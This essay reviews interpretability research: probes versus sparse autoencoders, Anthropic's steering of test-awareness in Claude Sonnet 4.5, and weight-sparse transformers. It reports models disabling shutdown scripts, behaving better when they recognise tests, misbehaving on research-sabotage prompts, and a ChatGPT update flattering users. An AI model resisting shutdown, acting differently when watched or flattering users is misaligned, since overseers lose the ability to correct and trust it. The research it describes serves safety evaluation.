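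Its new approach relies on proxy tasks, which are measurable problems in current models that stand in for problems the researchers expect in more powerful ones. For example, they want to stop future models from behaving differently when people test them. Those models don't exist yet, but the researchers can try to suppress a current model's awareness of being tested. But a proxy can mislead. A lie detector that only catches a model thinking "I should lie now" might get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss every model that lies more carefully.

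The team also recommends "method minimalism", or trying the simplest methods first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or let itself be shut down. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They never had to examine its activations. However, the team notes that another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

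Stephen Casper had already argued in a 2023 series of online posts, *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, that researchers should judge interpretability tools by whether they help engineers with practical problems.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

The team's disappointment with autoencoders came largely from comparing them with linear probes, which are about the simplest way to read information from a model's activations. A probe computes

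$$s = w\cdot h + b,$$

where $h$ is the list of activations at one place in the model. Researchers choose $w$ and $b$ by training on labelled examples, so that $s$ is high when the property they are looking for is present. An autoencoder first rewrites the activations as

$$h \approx \sum_i z_i\,d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $z_i$ is its strength. Researchers can then train a sparse probe that uses only a few of the strengths $z_i$.

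Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reported a comparison of this kind in 2025. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts to detect whether a user was asking for something harmful, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, some of which contained unfamiliar jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply). They expected the sparse probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

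Each probe's score was the chance that it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and over 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. Those that used about 20 features could, but they still did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

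Part of the problem is that the autoencoder discards information. When Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on its reconstructions instead of the original activations, the probes' score dropped by 0.002 on familiar prompts but 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is slightly unfair to autoencoders. An autoencoder feature for question marks separated harmful prompts from harmless ones very well, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this and similar patterns from the data before the final comparison. A linear probe trained on the original data would presumably have learned the same patterns and done worse on new prompts.

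One task also isn't much evidence about a general-purpose tool. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) covered 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. They imagined a practitioner who picks whichever of five ordinary methods does best on validation data, then uses it on a separate test set. They asked whether this practitioner would do better if autoencoder probes were added to the options. This avoids the common mistake of training many probes and declaring the one that happens to do best on the test set the winner.

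With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would choose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would fall slightly. Readable features also did not help on average when training sets were very small, imbalanced or contained wrong labels, the conditions where they seemed most likely to help. On eight tasks where the test prompts differed systematically from the training prompts, autoencoder probes often did worse than a linear probe.

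In one of those tasks, a probe had to detect the phrase "living room" after a change of language. An AI model ranked the probe's eight features by relevance, with mentions of living rooms first and materials for scientific experiments last. Keeping only the top feature raised the score by 0.024, so being able to interpret the features helped only a little.

The two studies aren't fully independent, because Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both. But *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says that the researchers wanted autoencoders to win, and that promising results kept disappearing when they tried harder to find a strong simple method to compare them with.

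Both studies tested autoencoders on tasks where someone already knew what to look for and had labelled examples. An autoencoder can sometimes find something that nobody thought to label, as the question marks show, which a linear probe can't do. The DeepMind team still considers autoencoders a powerful tool for this kind of discovery, but it stopped prioritizing them because they had not proved useful enough to justify the amount of work the field was putting into them.

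### How much understanding a useful tool needs

The DeepMind team's leading example of pragmatic work is Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model began to misbehave after researchers subtracted a direction associated with noticing tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* explains how they obtained such directions. For one of them, they gave the model the sentences "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario" and recorded its activations at the end of each. The steering vector $v$ is the difference, and steering replaces the activations $h$ with

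$$h' = h - \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ controls the strength. The researchers also tried directions from a sparse autoencoder. The results depended heavily on the test:

| Test | How often the model remarked that it was a test | Misaligned actions before steering | Misaligned actions after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts that tempt the model to misbehave | Over 80% | 0 | At most 8–9%; for most directions 5% or less |
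| 50 prompts about sabotaging research | 100% | 0 | At most a few per cent |
| Prompts about financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

The DeepMind team points out that a vector from a single pair of prompts worked best, despite all the effort researchers had put into autoencoders. That is a fair point about effort, but the autoencoder directions didn't fail. In longer simulated conversations, one of the two directions with the broadest effects was an autoencoder feature for fake or suspicious content.

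The team also concludes that partial understanding was enough. This seems right, but the result would mean little without *some* understanding. If the vector had combined awareness of tests with a tendency to behave ethically, subtracting it would have made the model behave badly for reasons unrelated to noticing tests, and the 8–9% figure would not have shown how the model behaves when it thinks a situation is real. Anthropic's researchers couldn't completely rule this out, but they thought it unlikely because the pairs of prompts did not mention good or bad behaviour. They also subtracted ten random autoencoder features of the same strength as the others, which produced no misaligned actions, so the effect was not simply a result of disturbing the model. The tool was useful for evaluating the model only because the researchers checked whether their explanation was true.

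Even after steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often on the 100 tempting prompts than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved about 11% of the time. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explains only part of the newer model's good behaviour.

### The case for complete understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the older goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which he describes as his personal opinion. One of his two reasons is that full understanding would help when several explanations fit a model's outward behaviour, as they might if the model were scheming against its developers. Gao compares this to fixing software. A programmer can print a few values and guess what went wrong, but a debugger shows what the program does at each step and often reveals mistaken assumptions the programmer had not noticed.

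His other reason is that future AI will probably differ a lot from current models. If people know why a safety method works, and not just that it has worked so far, they have a better chance of telling which changes will break it. Otherwise, it might stop working without warning.

A reader of the essay replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large AI system in mind. To answer even one question with certainty, they would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the system made the answer wrong. And if researchers settle for answers that are only more reliable, the reader saw no reason to call this ambitious rather than pragmatic. This is a good objection if success requires reaching complete understanding, but it matters less if researchers only need to get closer to it, which is nearer to Gao's view. He has no fully precise definition of complete understanding but suggests ways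 to measure progress. For instance, researchers could write an explanation of when each feature activates, replace the real activations with the ones the explanation predicts, and see how much worse the model becomes. He says that every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests of this sort that anyone has thought of.

### Networks trained to be readable

Gao's main evidence of progress comes from a study he led, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained small language models on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had only a few connections, which made it harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

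The researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. To remove a part, they fixed its activation at its average value, and they kept removing parts as long as the loss on the task stayed at 0.15 or below. A loss of 0.15 means the model typically gives the right answer a probability of about 86%. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. When the researchers removed only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

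One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. An early layer produces two signals, one that is positive for any quotation mark and one that is positive for a double mark but negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model writes.

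Gao compares his team's results with a 2022 analysis of how GPT-2 small identifies who receives something in a sentence. The circuit in that analysis had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the layers between them. Gao says his team can explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He admits that the comparison is awkward, because his team trained new models to be readable while the earlier researchers studied an existing one.

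The best test of these explanations is a mistake that Gao and colleagues predicted. Python programmers write lists in square brackets, and a list inside another list needs two closing brackets. One model decides how many to write by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, then checking whether the average is above a threshold. Some invented numbers, with a threshold of 0.15, show why this goes wrong:

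| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Brackets the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One (correct) |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two (correct) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One (wrong) |

The real model did fail on long nested lists. It also failed in the opposite direction when the researchers put extra opening brackets in a comment before a simple list. Someone who knew only that the model usually closed brackets correctly would have had little reason to test either case.

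Gao and colleagues studied three circuits by hand. They chose these circuits partly because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work. The circuits for harder tasks were less tidy, with some concepts still spread over several parts that also had other functions.

### Whether the results carry over to ordinary networks

A readable model is much less valuable if it works differently from the models people use. Sparse models won't replace ordinary ones, because they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to reach the same ability. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to keep their models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

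They have some evidence that the two kinds of model are alike. Ordinary models of similar ability also made mistakes on the long lists, as we would expect if they also average over brackets. But ordinary models might fail on long lists for some other reason, so the shared mistake is only suggestive.

A more direct approach is to train a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an ordinary model and back. Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, translated the change, and applied it to an ordinary four-layer model. The ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark where it should have written a double one. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. They call the results preliminary. The experiments show that researchers can use the sparse model to find a direction that controls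 the ordinary one, but not that both models reach the answer by the same steps.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) reports that a large fraction of the weights can be explained individually in sparse models, but not in ordinary ones. Weights of zero inflate this fraction because they need no explanation, but a substantial share of the nonzero weights could also be explained. This strengthens the case that sparse models are readable. It also means that explanations of individual weights can't simply be transferred to ordinary models, where a single weight may play different roles in many circuits.

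Even very small networks can remain unexplained. A January 2026 post, *AlgZoo*, is about uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters.

Gao and colleagues hope to build readable models about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and to learn from them which circuit designs to look for in the most advanced models. This plan depends on universality. Research on modular addition suggests that networks can share a general method while differing in the details, so a method such as "average, then compare with a threshold" is more likely to carry over than any particular set of connections. The DeepMind team, however, thinks future models will be so different that most discoveries about current ones matter mainly as evidence that a *method* works. The disagreement about what to study therefore comes partly from different expectations about how general the findings will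 be.

### Designing networks on purpose

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, wants to use an understanding of models to build better ones. Its *On Optimism for Interpretability* sets the goal of "intentional design", in which engineers would trace unwanted behaviour to its cause inside a model and edit that part without damaging the rest. It compares current training to fertilising a tree and letting it grow wild, and intentional design to growing a bonsai.

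One of Goodfire's examples is an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made the chatbot flatter its users excessively. OpenAI's testers had felt before the release that something was off. Goodfire suggests that better tools might have let them trace this impression to a specific change in the model. That is plausible, but it is a guess about tools that did not exist. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in persuading people that such tools are possible, although it says success is not guaranteed.

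Intentional design would have to meet both standards, usefulness and true understanding. An engineer who edits a model needs the edit to work and needs to know what else the edited part does and whether other circuits can produce the same behaviour.

### Whether useful explanations tend to be true

Success on a task is evidence for an explanation only if a wrong explanation would probably have failed. Suppose we start out thinking that an explanation is as likely to be true as false, and that a true one would succeed 90% of the time. If false ones would succeed 60% of the time, a success raises the probability that ours is true to only

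$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.6} = 60\%.$$

Suppose an explanation has a 50% chance of being true, and that true explanations always pass a given test. If false explanations would pass only 5% of the time, passing raises the chance that the explanation is true to about 95%. Correctly predicting that a model will fail on unusually long lists is closer to this kind of test. Slightly improving a classifier is weaker evidence, since many things can do that even if the explanation is false.

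Failure on a task can be equally hard to interpret. Smith and colleagues list several reasons why their sparse probes might have lost to a linear probe. The autoencoder may have missed some of the model's real concepts, or "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of those concepts, in which case even a perfect list of them would not have produced a good sparse probe. This result therefore shows that the autoencoder was the worse tool for this job, but it doesn't show that its features are false.

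### Steam engines before thermodynamics

People often control things before they understand them. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, but Sadi Carnot didn't publish the ideas that led to thermodynamics until 1824. If engineers had waited for the theory, they would have had no engines to apply it to. Pragmatic researchers can fairly cite cases like this against the claim that AI safety needs a full science of neural networks first.

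James Watt improved the steam engine without knowing the laws of thermodynamics, but he had a correct explanation of why one part of it wasted steam. The cylinder in Newcomen's engine cooled down and had to be heated again on every stroke. In the 1760s Watt added a separate chamber where the steam could condense, so the cylinder stayed hot and the engine used much less fuel. His work is a good precedent for mechanistic interpretability, and it supports studying particular mechanisms more than it supports ignoring them or waiting for general laws.

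The laws later told engineers something they could not have learned from any one engine. In modern terms, the largest fraction of heat that an engine can turn into work is

$$1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}},$$

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine that takes in steam at 100°C and releases heat at 20°C can't do better than about 21%. Raising the steam to 300°C lifts the limit to about 49%. Carnot reached his conclusions while treating heat as a fluid that can't be created or destroyed, which is false. So even a very useful theory can contain a serious mistake about what is going on.

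The comparison with AI is weakest where safety matters most. A mine owner could see whether the water was going down, but developers can't always tell whether a safety method has worked, because a model that recognises tests may behave well only during them. Gao's argument for looking inside models is strongest in these cases, although the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that researchers can make some progress on them while still far from full understanding.

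### Whether near-term tasks can judge basic research

The DeepMind team recommends that researchers explore freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that would confirm what they found. If they can't find one after a real effort, they should usually move on. This rule might stop the most important work. Carnot's 1824 book, for example, attracted little attention for about ten years, and nobody could have defended it when it came out by pointing to a better engine.

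The team accepts that undirected research sometimes leads to the biggest discoveries, but its members disagree about how much of it the field should do. They think the field does too much of it now because many researchers enjoy it. Unlike Carnot, they also have a reason to hurry, since they take seriously the possibility that AI will match human abilities within two to five years.

The DeepMind team's leading example doesn't quite fit the team's advice. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic ran the steering experiment, told them it began with curiosity about what would happen if the model believed it was in real use. He finds objective tasks helpful for checking a result at the end but not for guiding the research, and he is wary of focusing on them too much. The DeepMind team replies that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, so other researchers may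 not be able to work the same way.

The rule is easier to defend than it sounds, because a proxy task does not have to be useful in itself. The team says it can be a prediction that follows from an explanation and might turn out wrong, and gives handmade examples that fool a model as one possibility. Gao and colleagues' long lists would qualify, even though making a model close brackets incorrectly has little practical use. It is reasonable to require basic researchers to make such a prediction fairly soon, but much harder to justify requiring them to show that it will make AI safer, because the value of a general finding may depend on models that nobody has built yet.
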